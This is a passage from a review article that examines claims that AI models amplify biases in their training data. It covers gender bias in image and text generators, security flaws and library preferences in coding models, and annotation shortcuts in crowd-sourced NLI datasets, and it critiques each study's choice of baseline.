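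The model seemed to amplify the bias in its training data by an average of 12.57 percentage points, with bias measured as distance from an even gender split. But none of the prompts named a gender, while 59.5% of the captions did, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name. Captions were also more likely to name a gender when it was the less expected one. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women named the gender, compared with 30% of those for men. Including these captions therefore makes the training data look more balanced than it is among captions that, like the prompts, name no gender.

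The paper uses engineers to illustrate the problem. Women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, which looks like 15 percentage points of amplification. However, women appear in 40% of the training images whose captions mention gender and 10% of those whose captions don't. If the two kinds of caption are equally common, the overall figure is 25%. A model that perfectly learned what engineers look like when the caption doesn't mention gender would generate women 10% of the time, so its amplification relative to those captions would be zero.

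In the paper's appendix, women make up 20.6% of the sampled training images of engineers and between 0% and 2.6% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, depending on the prompt. Even if the baseline were 10%, the amplification would be at least seven percentage points. The choice of comparison set can create amplification, but it probably did not create all of it for engineers.

Seshadri and colleagues also used software to find the 500 captions for each occupation that were most similar to each prompt. Captions can differ from prompts because they often describe clothes, activities and places, and they may use a job title in another sense. For example, "president" in a caption may refer to the head of a local business association, while the model usually draws a national leader.

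| Training images used for comparison | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (points) | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption with the job title | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions that name no gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The generated images were the same in every row. Changing only the baseline removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification.

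The rest depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With both restrictions, version 1.4 amplified the bias by 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Women made up 9% of the attorneys in portrait photos but 65% of the attorneys "at work", so a study that used only one of these prompts could have found that most attorneys were shown as men or that most were shown as women.

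In a final test, the researchers used the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Part of this result is trivial, because when a caption named a gender, the model drew that gender 98% of the time. For captions that named no gender, amplification was 2.05 points, small but statistically different from zero. The model therefore comes close to reproducing the bias in its data when prompts match the training captions.

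However, people who use image generators rarely type training captions. With the four short prompts, between 1% and 7% of the generated chefs were women, compared with 28% of chefs in the sampled training images. The narrower baseline helps explain that gap, but users still see very few female chefs.

The averages also leave out occupations whose majority gender changed, which excluded 14 of the 62 occupations for the first prompt. Women were 30% of the surgeons in the training sample but 83% of those the model generated. This reversal is not amplification, but it departs from the data much more than the average suggests. Some of the differences may not come from LAION, because Stable Diffusion processes prompts with part of CLIP, and OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data.

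### How well the corpus predicts the model

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined the link between data and models on a larger scale. They used software to find and label people throughout LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of about 400 million captioned images, and assigned perceived gender labels to nearly 200 million figures. In a check on 648 images, the software never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender where human annotators found it unclear or saw a mixed group.

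The researchers then counted how often women and men appeared in images whose captions contained particular terms. A straight line fitted to these counts predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion trained on the dataset.

This is good evidence that the models' associations follow the corpus, but it does not measure amplification. If every association were twice as skewed in the model as in the data, a straight line would still predict the model's bias perfectly. The unexplained 30% to 40% could include labelling errors, associations that the counts missed and differences between captions and prompts, so it does not necessarily come from the model.

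Changing the corpus while keeping the model's design fixed is a better test of whether the corpus causes the bias. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained four sizes of BERT, a small language model that fills in missing words, on either Wikipedia or web text from Common Crawl. The models ranged from 11 to 110 million parameters. Larger models showed more gender stereotyping when trained on Wikipedia, and produced more negative descriptions of groups such as religious minorities when trained on web text. Wikipedia's articles about occupations contained more male pronouns, which may explain the gender stereotyping. The study shows that the choice of corpus matters, but it did not measure bias in the data and in the models on the same scale.

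### OLMo and Dolma

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made that comparison for text, using OLMo 7B, an open language model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then gave the base model 23 sentence openings, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and generated 50 continuations of each under four decoding settings. They also tested a version trained on example answers to requests (instruction tuning) and another that was then also trained on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning).

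The stereotype score is the average distance from an even split. A score of 0.25 means the typical occupation is divided 75% to 25%.

| | Stereotype score | Average change in women's share from Dolma (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | – |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.52 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.21 | +10.53 |
| After preference tuning | 0.25 | +27.12 |

In the last column, the paper calls positive values "amplification" and negative values "de-amplification", but these terms refer to women's share, not bias. Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in Dolma, so lowering women's share usually made the bias worse. The base model therefore appears to amplify bias even though its value is negative.

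The stereotype score, like other measures of distance from an even split, does not show which gender is overrepresented. The preference-tuned model has the same score as Dolma, but the paper's figures imply that women's share in architecture and engineering was about 19% in Dolma and 70% in that model's output.

### Whether the caption problem applies to text

The base model's score is 0.10 (ten percentage points) higher than Dolma's. Thaler and colleagues did not narrow their baseline, and this gap is close to the 12.57 points that Seshadri and colleagues found before narrowing theirs.

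The same confound could easily affect the counts for Dolma. The list of gendered words includes "man" and "male", so a phrase such as "male nurse" counts towards the total, while the prompts never specify a gender. If writers mention gender mostly when it is unexpected, as they do in image captions, Dolma will look more balanced than the sentences in it that resemble the prompts. A gendered word may also refer to someone other than the worker. In "The doctor examined her", "her" refers to the patient but counts towards women's share of doctors.

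The researchers also counted gendered words differently in Dolma and in the generated text. A Dolma sentence could contribute both male and female words, but they discarded any generated text that contained both. Suppose an occupation appears in 60 sentences with one male word each, 20 with one female word each, and 20 with one of each. Counting every word gives 80 male words and 40 female ones, a male share of 67%. Discarding the mixed sentences raises it to 75%. A model that copied these sentences exactly would therefore seem to amplify the bias by eight percentage points.

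These problems could explain some or all of the gap. A fairer test would find sentences in Dolma that start like the prompts, without naming a gender, and apply the same counting rule to them and to the model's output. The strong correlation between Dolma and the base model is more reliable, because it does not require the two sets of percentages to be on the same scale.

Decoding had little measured effect. In a regression, prompt type and decoding setting together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. Under the temperature formula, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7, as one setting did, would raise a 75% majority to 83% for a choice made in a single token. But the regression was a poor test of this, because lower temperatures should raise women's share in occupations that lean female and reduce it in those that lean male, and the two effects partly cancel out.

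### Post-training and the reversal of the skew

Both tuned versions of OLMo 7B wrote about women more often than the base model did. In the instruction-tuning examples, 61% of gender associations were male and 39% were female, a more balanced split than in Dolma. In the preference data, the better answers had an average gender imbalance of 12.8%, compared with 20.4% for the worse ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference taught the model to mention women more often. This is plausible because preference training rewards whatever separates the better answers from the worse ones, and nothing in that process limits the shift to an even split.

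The base model, however, continued sentences, while the tuned models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]". Some of the change between them may therefore come from asking for a character profile rather than from the tuning.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the newer OLMo 3 through more stages. They tested the 7-billion-parameter base model and the versions after instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning that used tasks with checkable answers. Each version wrote short life stories about workers in 15 occupations without being told their gender, for a total of 9,600 stories. Another language model then labelled each character's gender. On stories where the researchers had specified the gender, its labels were right 90.5% of the time.

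All three later versions wrote about women more often. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Odds are the ratio of women to men, so the effect on women's share depends on where it starts:

| Women's share in the base model (examples) | Odds × 2.31 | Odds × 2.77 | Odds × 3.14 |
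|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

When post-training shifts a model's gender associations toward women, male-dominated occupations move closer to balance and female-dominated ones move further from it. Post-training can therefore reduce the base model's bias for engineers while increasing it for nurses, and an average across occupations would hide both changes.

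Differences between occupations were far larger than the effect of post-training. Compared with artists, the odds of a female character across all versions were 8.21 times as high for secretaries and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. Tripling the odds for an occupation where 1% of the characters are women raises their share to about 3%.

The steady rise from stage to stage is less certain than it appears from the three figures, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62). The base model's prompt also differed from the others in that it ended with the opening words of a story. Among the three later versions, which shared a prompt, the odds rose only 1.36-fold from first to last.

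Decoding had a larger effect here than in the study of OLMo 7B. Gadhia and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1 and found more female characters at lower temperatures. Their regression implies that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 multiplies the odds of a female character by about 2.6, which is similar to the effect of post-training.

The cause of the increase in female characters is still unclear. In the instruction-tuning data, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones (52% of the two combined), and mentions of the occupations were mostly male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither pattern can explain the increase.

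But the whole tuning dataset is again too broad a baseline. The researchers labelled occupations using only the users' messages, while the model learns to write from the responses. The most relevant examples would be responses that invent a worker whose gender the user did not specify. If most of those workers were women, a few thousand examples might be enough to cause the shift. Skobelev and colleagues found that about 3,000 survey answers could largely correct the variety of a model's responses. Nobody has yet reported how many of the invented workers in OLMo 3's tuning data are women.

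Gadhia and colleagues compared the base model with US employment figures rather than with its pre-training corpus, so their results also do not show whether it amplified or dampened the bias in that corpus. In a preliminary test of 84 occupations, the base model already wrote about women more often than expected from their share of US employment in nearly all of them. Post-training widened this gap for all but the most male-dominated jobs.

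Counting characters also misses differences in content, because a model can write about women more often and still write a narrower range of stories about them. Post-training made stories more varied in content by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations when the prompt specified a man. When it specified a woman, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after instruction tuning and statistically indistinguishable from zero after the later stages.

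### Claims of amplification without a matching baseline

Several recent papers use "amplification" for comparisons that cannot establish it in the sense used here. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested a version of BERT trained on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black male" into 98 sentences and measured how they changed the probability of words such as "agitated" and "refused". Of 32 statistically significant differences from the results for white men, 21 went in the opposite direction to the word counts in the hospital notes. Soetan concludes that the model amplifies bias and that most of the bias does not come from its data.

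These 21 differences reverse the baseline pattern rather than amplify it. The baseline is also a poor match for the test. Soetan counted words in the notes of patients whose race appeared in separate hospital records, but ClinicalBERT learned only from the notes. If a note does not mention a patient's race, the model cannot link the note's wording to the phrase "Black male". Soetan acknowledges that such descriptions may be rare in the notes and that the counts ignore context.

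The counts are also unreliable. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which suggests a sample of only about 2,100 words, where a single occurrence would produce that rate. The rates for Hispanic patients imply a sample of about 2,400 words. The paper lists only 17 of the 32 significant differences, and its two sets of figures for "compliance" disagree about whether the word is more common in notes about Black patients or white patients. The audit is therefore very weak evidence about how ClinicalBERT relates to its training data.

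*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) provides much stronger evidence, but on a different question. It reports that women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. The researchers also had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it rated older applicants more highly, and age helped men more than women.

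This is good evidence of bias, and the comparison of otherwise similar names makes the résumé result hard to dismiss. But the paper's baselines are the census and the other résumés, not ChatGPT's training data, which OpenAI has not published. The choice of baseline affects whether the result counts as amplification. Female celebrities were 6.5 years younger than male ones in images from the film database IMDb. Compared with that gap, a difference of 1.6 years would count as dampening, although celebrity photographs are no better a baseline for résumés. The study's analysis of online text does not solve this problem, because it uses language models such as GPT-2 to measure the associations, and any bias those models added would be part of the measurement.

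Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) make the broadest claim in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, arguing that language models amplify human cognitive distortions rather than mirror them. They cite five studies and say that research typically finds larger effects in models than in their training data and the people who produced it. But they note that researchers did nearly all the reviewed work without access to training data, so most of it could not have compared the models with that data. According to Seshadri and colleagues, one of the five studies, on image generators, used real-world statistics as its baseline.

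Some of the studies they cite do find stronger biases in models than in human participants, which matters to anyone who might replace a human decision-maker with a model. But a few hundred participants are not a sample of everyone whose writing is in the corpus, and post-training may have changed the model since it learned from that writing.

Their argument that models can acquire new biases is stronger. They cite experiments in which language models preferred text written by other language models. In other experiments they cite, models developed biases towards invented social groups while choosing between equally good candidates. Because the groups were invented, the corpus could not have contained prejudices about them. Cleaner training data might therefore not remove every bias, even if a model reproduced all the gender associations in its corpus exactly.

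## Audits of coding models whose training data are closed

The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish their training data, and neither do most companies that release downloadable models, such as Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often an insecure pattern or a particular library appears in the data. They can still audit the models by giving them many programming tasks and examining the code they produce. An audit measures the skew in a model's output, but calculating amplification also requires measuring the skew in its training data.

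### Security audits

The best-known early audit, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), gave GitHub Copilot 89 scenarios, each chosen because it could easily lead to a particular security flaw. About 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. Everyday programming involves fewer such risks, so this figure is not an estimate of how often Copilot wrote insecure code in normal use.

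The study also had no human comparison. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) made one by finding C and C++ code in which programmers had introduced a vulnerability and later fixed it, then asking Copilot to write that part of the code. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability about 33% of the time and the fix about 25% of the time. They concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. But this comparison has the same selection problem as the Java bugs used to test Codex, because the programmers had made the mistake in every case.

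More recent audits give very different rates. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave each of seven models 500 security-critical prompts and flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting programs as vulnerable. The rates ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. For 1,055 programs, about 30% of the total, the Z3 solver found input values that would trigger the flaw.

These figures probably overstate the risk. The prompts all concerned risky tasks, the models were older or cheaper, and the two researchers founded the company whose analyser counted the flaws. The proofs for one common flaw, a request for memory whose size calculation overflows, also assume 32-bit arithmetic. On most current computers, C does this calculation in 64 bits, so the paper's example of about a billion items would request roughly 4 gigabytes without overflowing. However, the researchers confirmed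 six of seven selected flaws with crashes or working attacks.

A more reliable method is to run each program and attack it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 380,800 programs from 32 models this way. Each of the 119 tasks asked for a single function and involved a security risk that the prompt did not mention. Among the newest flagship models from seven developers, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

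OpenAI's rate had fallen from 30% for GPT-4o. Google's had barely changed since Gemini 1.5 Pro, because the number of working programs grew about as fast as the number of secure ones. Some flaws persisted in almost every model. For example, the models rarely removed line breaks from text before writing it to a log, and an attacker can use those line breaks to forge log entries.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, set harder tasks for coding agents, which can read files, run commands and test their own work. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code and asked six agents to rewrite it from a description that did not mention security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, asking the agent to rewrite a function, a file or a larger part of the project. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure in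 only 25.1% of the 450 tasks.

Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote code that worked but was insecure 13% of the time in the first study and 64% of the time in the second. The second study used vulnerabilities from real projects and favoured those with large, complicated fixes. Neither figure is the model's general rate of insecure code, and the choice of tasks can affect the measured rate more than the choice of model.

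Adding one sentence to the prompt can also change the result. Wu and colleagues repeated the tasks with four of the agents after adding a request for secure code with no plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working code, no reminder | Working code, with reminder | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
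| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Three of the models could therefore write secure code for many tasks where they had not done so by default. (Qwen's developers co-wrote the study and used Qwen3.8-Max to prepare its tests and descriptions, but the model ranked in the middle of the group.) Other audits found reminders less effective. In a smaller test by Blain and Noiseux, security instructions reduced the share of flagged programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that more than 13% of frontier models' code remained vulnerable even when the prompt included security guidelines.

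The agents' failures offer some evidence of copying. Security experts examined 120 failed attempts for Wu and colleagues and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code, including its vulnerability. The agents had no internet access, and the researchers had removed the project's history, so the models probably learned this code in training. However, the audit cannot show how many vulnerable and repaired copies the training data contained.

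### A path-traversal flaw from 2010

Path traversal, a vulnerability with a well-documented history on the public web, lets an attacker read files outside the folder that a web server is supposed to share. Each "../" in a requested address moves up one folder, so an address with enough of them can reach the computer's password file. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025) traced a short, vulnerable file server written for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser.

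The oldest copy found was a code snippet posted on GitHub in 2010. In 2012 a developer warned that it was vulnerable, but others tested it and declared it safe. They had probably used a web browser or a standard download tool, which removes "../" from an address before sending it. An attacker can use a tool that keeps the "../". By 2015 the code had reached Mozilla's developer documentation and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, where one page containing it has more than 758,000 views. Several programming courses also taught it.

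Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for similar code, filtered the results with Semgrep, and automatically ran and attacked the remaining programs. Their attacks succeeded against 1,756 projects. This is a minimum count of vulnerable projects, because GitHub limits search results and many programs did not start automatically.

The researchers then asked eight chatbots, counting different settings of Microsoft's Copilot separately, to write a file server without third-party libraries. Each chatbot did this ten times, and 76 of the 80 programs were vulnerable. When they asked for a secure version in a follow-up message, 42 of 80 were still vulnerable. When they asked for secure code from the start, 56 of 80 were vulnerable.

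The chatbots very likely learned the flaw from public code or tutorials, although the study could not determine which. Their vulnerability rate was 95%, so the rate in the training data could be at most five points higher, and the chatbots could have dampened the flaw only slightly. But the study does not show whether they reproduced or amplified it, because the figure of 1,756 projects covers only vulnerable servers, and nobody counted the safe servers that did the same job.

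Many developers would use a ready-made library to serve files, but the researchers ruled that out in the prompt, which made the old example more relevant. A fair baseline would include only public file servers written without such libraries.

The chatbots in this experiment are now old, but path traversal remains common. In the tests by de Moura and colleagues, at least half of the working programs that each of the newest models wrote for path-traversal tasks were vulnerable, except for those by GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

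### Libraries and programming languages

Models also have habits, such as preferring certain libraries, that are not security flaws. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 525 Python tasks whose descriptions did not name the library in the reference solution. Each model answered every task three times, with instructions to use at least one external library.

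Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries across the 525 tasks. Twist and colleagues consider this a lack of variety, since more than 7,000 Python libraries have over 100,000 downloads. However, the reference solutions used only 34 libraries, so each model's choices were about as varied as theirs.

The results for NumPy, a numerical computing library, are stronger evidence of a skew. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. But a task counted if any of its answers imported NumPy, while each task had only one reference solution. A model that used NumPy at random in 20% of its answers would use it in at least one of three answers for 49% of tasks. Comparing individual answers with the reference solutions would be fairer.

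The models also favoured older libraries. They used pandas, a data-analysis library from 2010, in 58% of the tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative. In a separate test that asked them to start a web server project, they used Flask (2010) in 88% of answers and FastAPI (2018) in 9%. The researchers chose Polars and FastAPI for comparison because they were gaining GitHub stars faster, which measures recent popularity. A training corpus contains many years of code, so a model that reproduced its corpus exactly would also favour older libraries.

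To test which programming languages models prefer, Twist and colleagues asked each model to start five projects 100 times each. Python is usually a poor choice for these projects, which included a low-latency trading platform. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. On ordinary programming exercises that did not specify a language, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of tasks.

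When the researchers asked the models which programming language was best for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of 40 cases. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar inconsistency in 13 models, which often preferred one solution when the solutions were described in words and the other when they were given the code.

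Models may also write insecure code that they can recognise as insecure. Blain and Noiseux found that models identified a vulnerability in 70 of 89 flawed programs they had written. But the test included no safe programs, so a model that labelled every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

Coding models' library preferences may be weaker in real projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined changes that coding agents proposed to existing software and found a much wider variety of libraries than earlier tests had found with isolated prompts. However, an agent working on an existing project can see which libraries the project already uses, so its choices are weaker evidence of the model's own preferences.

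### Outdated calls and versions

Library developers mark old functions as deprecated to tell programmers to stop using them. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 25% to 38% of models' calls to eight Python libraries used deprecated functions. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) attributes such calls to corpora that mix code written for old and new versions. This explanation is plausible and would not require the models to amplify any bias. If a function was current for eight years and its replacement has existed for two, a corpus may well contain more examples of the old one.

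Models also recommend old versions of whole libraries. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to state the version of each library they used. The versions were typically released 9 to 31 months before the end of the model's training data. Among tasks where a model named a version, 36.7% to 55.7% included at least one version with a publicly catalogued vulnerability.

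In 72% to 91% of these cases, the vulnerability was public before the model's training data ended. The models may therefore have had access to the warning, but they could have seen it only a few times and the old version number in thousands of projects. All ten models chose much the same risky versions, which suggests a shared cause, such as similar public code. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them current version information from an outside source helped considerably.

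These are percentages of tasks, and one task can involve several libraries. A better test of amplification would compare the library versions in the models' code with those in public projects from the same period.

### Cloud providers

Market share seems a natural baseline for judging a model's choice of commercial services. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven models to write Python code for 30 purposes, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. The models strongly favoured Google and Amazon. In cloud-hosting code, they used Amazon more than 30% of the time, close to its 32% market share, but used Microsoft Azure only 2% of the time, despite its 23% share.

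The large gap for Azure does not measure amplification, because market share is only a stand-in for Azure's unknown share of the training data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Large companies may spend heavily on Azure while publishing little of the code that uses it. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which could have steered the models away from some commercial products.

Comparing models avoids some of these problems. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested ten models whose developers sell cloud services or have close ties to a company that does. As controls, they used three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no such ties to the services in the test. If every model chooses Google's services more often because they are common in public code, the controls should do so too, and subtracting the controls' rate removes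 this shared effect.

Six of the ten models still favoured the affiliated company's services by a statistically significant margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services more often than the controls did, by 18.8 percentage points when answering a single prompt and by 39.2 points when working as an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them less often than the controls did on single prompts but 16.3 points more often as an agent.

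Public code that all the models were trained on is therefore unlikely to explain the whole preference. Something specific to each developer probably contributes, such as extra examples of its own products in the training data or choices made during post-training. Catal and colleagues do not claim to know the cause or to have found deliberate favouritism.

### Social bias in decision code

Twist and colleagues report that other researchers have found social biases in generated code. One way to test for them is to ask a model to write a function that makes decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a loan, and then run the function on pairs of applicants who differ only in gender or race. If the decision differs within a pair, the function discriminates directly. A function that passes this test can still discriminate indirectly, for example by using postcodes that are closely linked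 to race.

This test can reveal harm without any knowledge of the corpus. To show amplification, researchers would also have to run it on similar functions written by people. They need to word the task as carefully as in the studies of gender in image generators, because listing gender among the applicant's details makes the model more likely to use it.

### Comparisons with public repositories

An audit measures the combined influence of the training data, prompt, post-training and decoding. De Moura and colleagues found a clear example of the prompt's influence in code that reads YAML, a common format for settings files. Among working programs, 80% of those in Python were insecure, compared with none in JavaScript. The Python prompts already contained an import of an unsafe loading tool, and most programs used it, while the JavaScript tool was safe by default. Someone who saw only the output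 might have blamed insecure Python code in the training data.

The models' default temperatures may have affected the library results. Twist and colleagues found that models with a higher default temperature used a wider variety of libraries, but these were also the closed commercial models, which may differ in other ways.

The measured rate of flaws also depends on how they are detected. On one set of 250 programs, Blain and Noiseux's analyser flagged 64.8%, while the widely used tools Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 7.6%. In an earlier study that de Moura and colleagues cite, a static analyser found the expected flaw in 18% of Copilot's programs and people found it in 74%. Applying one tool to the model's code and another to human code could therefore falsely suggest amplification or hide it.

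The best available substitute for the training data is public code that performs the tasks described in the prompts. For the file servers, researchers could collect Node.js servers written before the model's training cut-off, keep those without third-party libraries, and attack them the same way as the generated ones. For libraries, they could count imports in public programs that perform similar tasks. The sample must include code that was correct from the start.

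Public code differs from a filtered and deduplicated training corpus, which may also include private or machine-generated examples. Researchers could account for some of these differences by calculating several baselines, such as one that counts every copy of a file and one that counts each distinct file once. If the model's output is more skewed than all of them, amplification is a more likely explanation.

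The strongest hint of amplification in these audits is that none of the 4,000 answers Twist and colleagues collected to their five project descriptions used Rust. If the answers were independent, the models' true rate of using Rust for those prompts was probably below 0.1%. Rust is a well-known choice for fast, concurrent software, and its share of comparable public projects is almost certainly higher than that. But nobody has counted those projects, and a count would not show whether the corpus, post-training or decoding had removed Rust from the answers.

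Researchers could check how well public code substitutes for closed training data by auditing a model with a published corpus, such as StarCoder2. They would estimate amplification once from a sample of GitHub code and once from the actual training data. If the two estimates were close, the GitHub method would be more credible for closed models, although those models may have had much more post-training.

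## Studies of crowd workers' labels and ratings

Datasets that crowd workers wrote or labelled are easier to study than closed training corpora because researchers can read the instructions, count the labels and often see who produced each example. Annotators have their own habits, which models learn along with the task.

### Shortcuts in written examples

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis must be true, might be true or must be false given the premise. For SNLI, a standard dataset, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than always giving the most common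 answer, which would have been right 34% of the time on SNLI. The classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI and 54% on MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources.

The workers used shortcuts to write hypotheses quickly. To contradict a caption, they often added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write something that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their example of a hypothesis that must be true described two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors", and both words became associated with hypotheses of that kind.

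Three leading models of the time, which were given both sentences, scored 85% to 87% on SNLI. They scored 92% to 93% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, but only 69% to 73% on the rest.

The researchers did not measure amplification, but these figures allow a rough estimate. The shortcut gives the right answer for 67% of test examples. On the rest, a model can give two wrong answers, one of which is the shortcut's. If half of the models' mistakes on those examples were the shortcut's answer, the models matched the shortcut about 67% of the time, the same rate as the correct answers, and so reproduced the bias without amplifying it. If all of those mistakes were the shortcut's answer, the models matched it about 72% of the time, which is five points of amplification.

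The models did almost as well on MultiNLI examples from genres they had not trained on. But the hypothesis-only classifier was also nearly as accurate on those examples (52%), probably because workers wrote them following the same procedure. A test on new subject matter can therefore miss a shortcut that comes from how people collected the data.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar shortcuts in inference data written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways.

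### Annotators absent from training

A small group of people often writes most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether BERT learned the habits of individual writers in three datasets. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised BERT's accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the gain on one dataset, CommonsenseQA, was not statistically significant. BERT could also identify the most prolific CommonsenseQA writers from their questions alone.

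The researchers then tested the model on examples from groups of five people whose work was not in its training data, and compared the results with those from random splits of the same size.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Change in accuracy on unseen writers (points, five groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 5,457 | 84 | −23 to −12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | −10 to +7 |
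| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | −5 to +3 |

The OpenBookQA result rests on small tests of roughly 40 to 130 questions each. Some writers may also have written harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples from the test set into the training set, keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples barely changed in MultiNLI, but it rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions in those two datasets were not inherently too hard. The gains could come from repeated topics as well as a familiar style.

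This is evidence of poor generalisation to new people. It does not show amplification, because the researchers did not compare a skew in the model's answers with the same skew in the labels.

### Patterns copied from the instructions

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, traced some of these habits to the people who design the task. They examined 14 language benchmarks and identified the most common word pattern in the examples that each benchmark's instructions gave workers. On average, 73% of the instruction examples followed that pattern, as did about 61% of the examples that workers then wrote.

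Overall, the pattern was less common in workers' questions than in the instruction examples, but in five datasets workers amplified it. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, questions asking for a name made up 36% of the instruction examples and 57% of the training questions. The percentages for the instructions are crude because the instructions contained so few examples. In MultiRC, another of the five, the instruction figure of 14% was one example out of seven.

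Some patterns, such as starting a question with "what is", would be common anyway. But when the researchers collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing workers any examples, the dominant pattern became much rarer, so the examples had caused at least part of the skew.

Next, Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. They tested two sizes of the T5 language model on six datasets. The table gives the average F1 scores, which measure how closely the models' answers match the reference answers.

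| Training questions | Model | F1 on questions with the pattern | F1 on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the pattern | T5-base | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| Only those with the pattern | T5-large | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| All | T5-base | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| All | T5-large | 54.8 | 53.4 |

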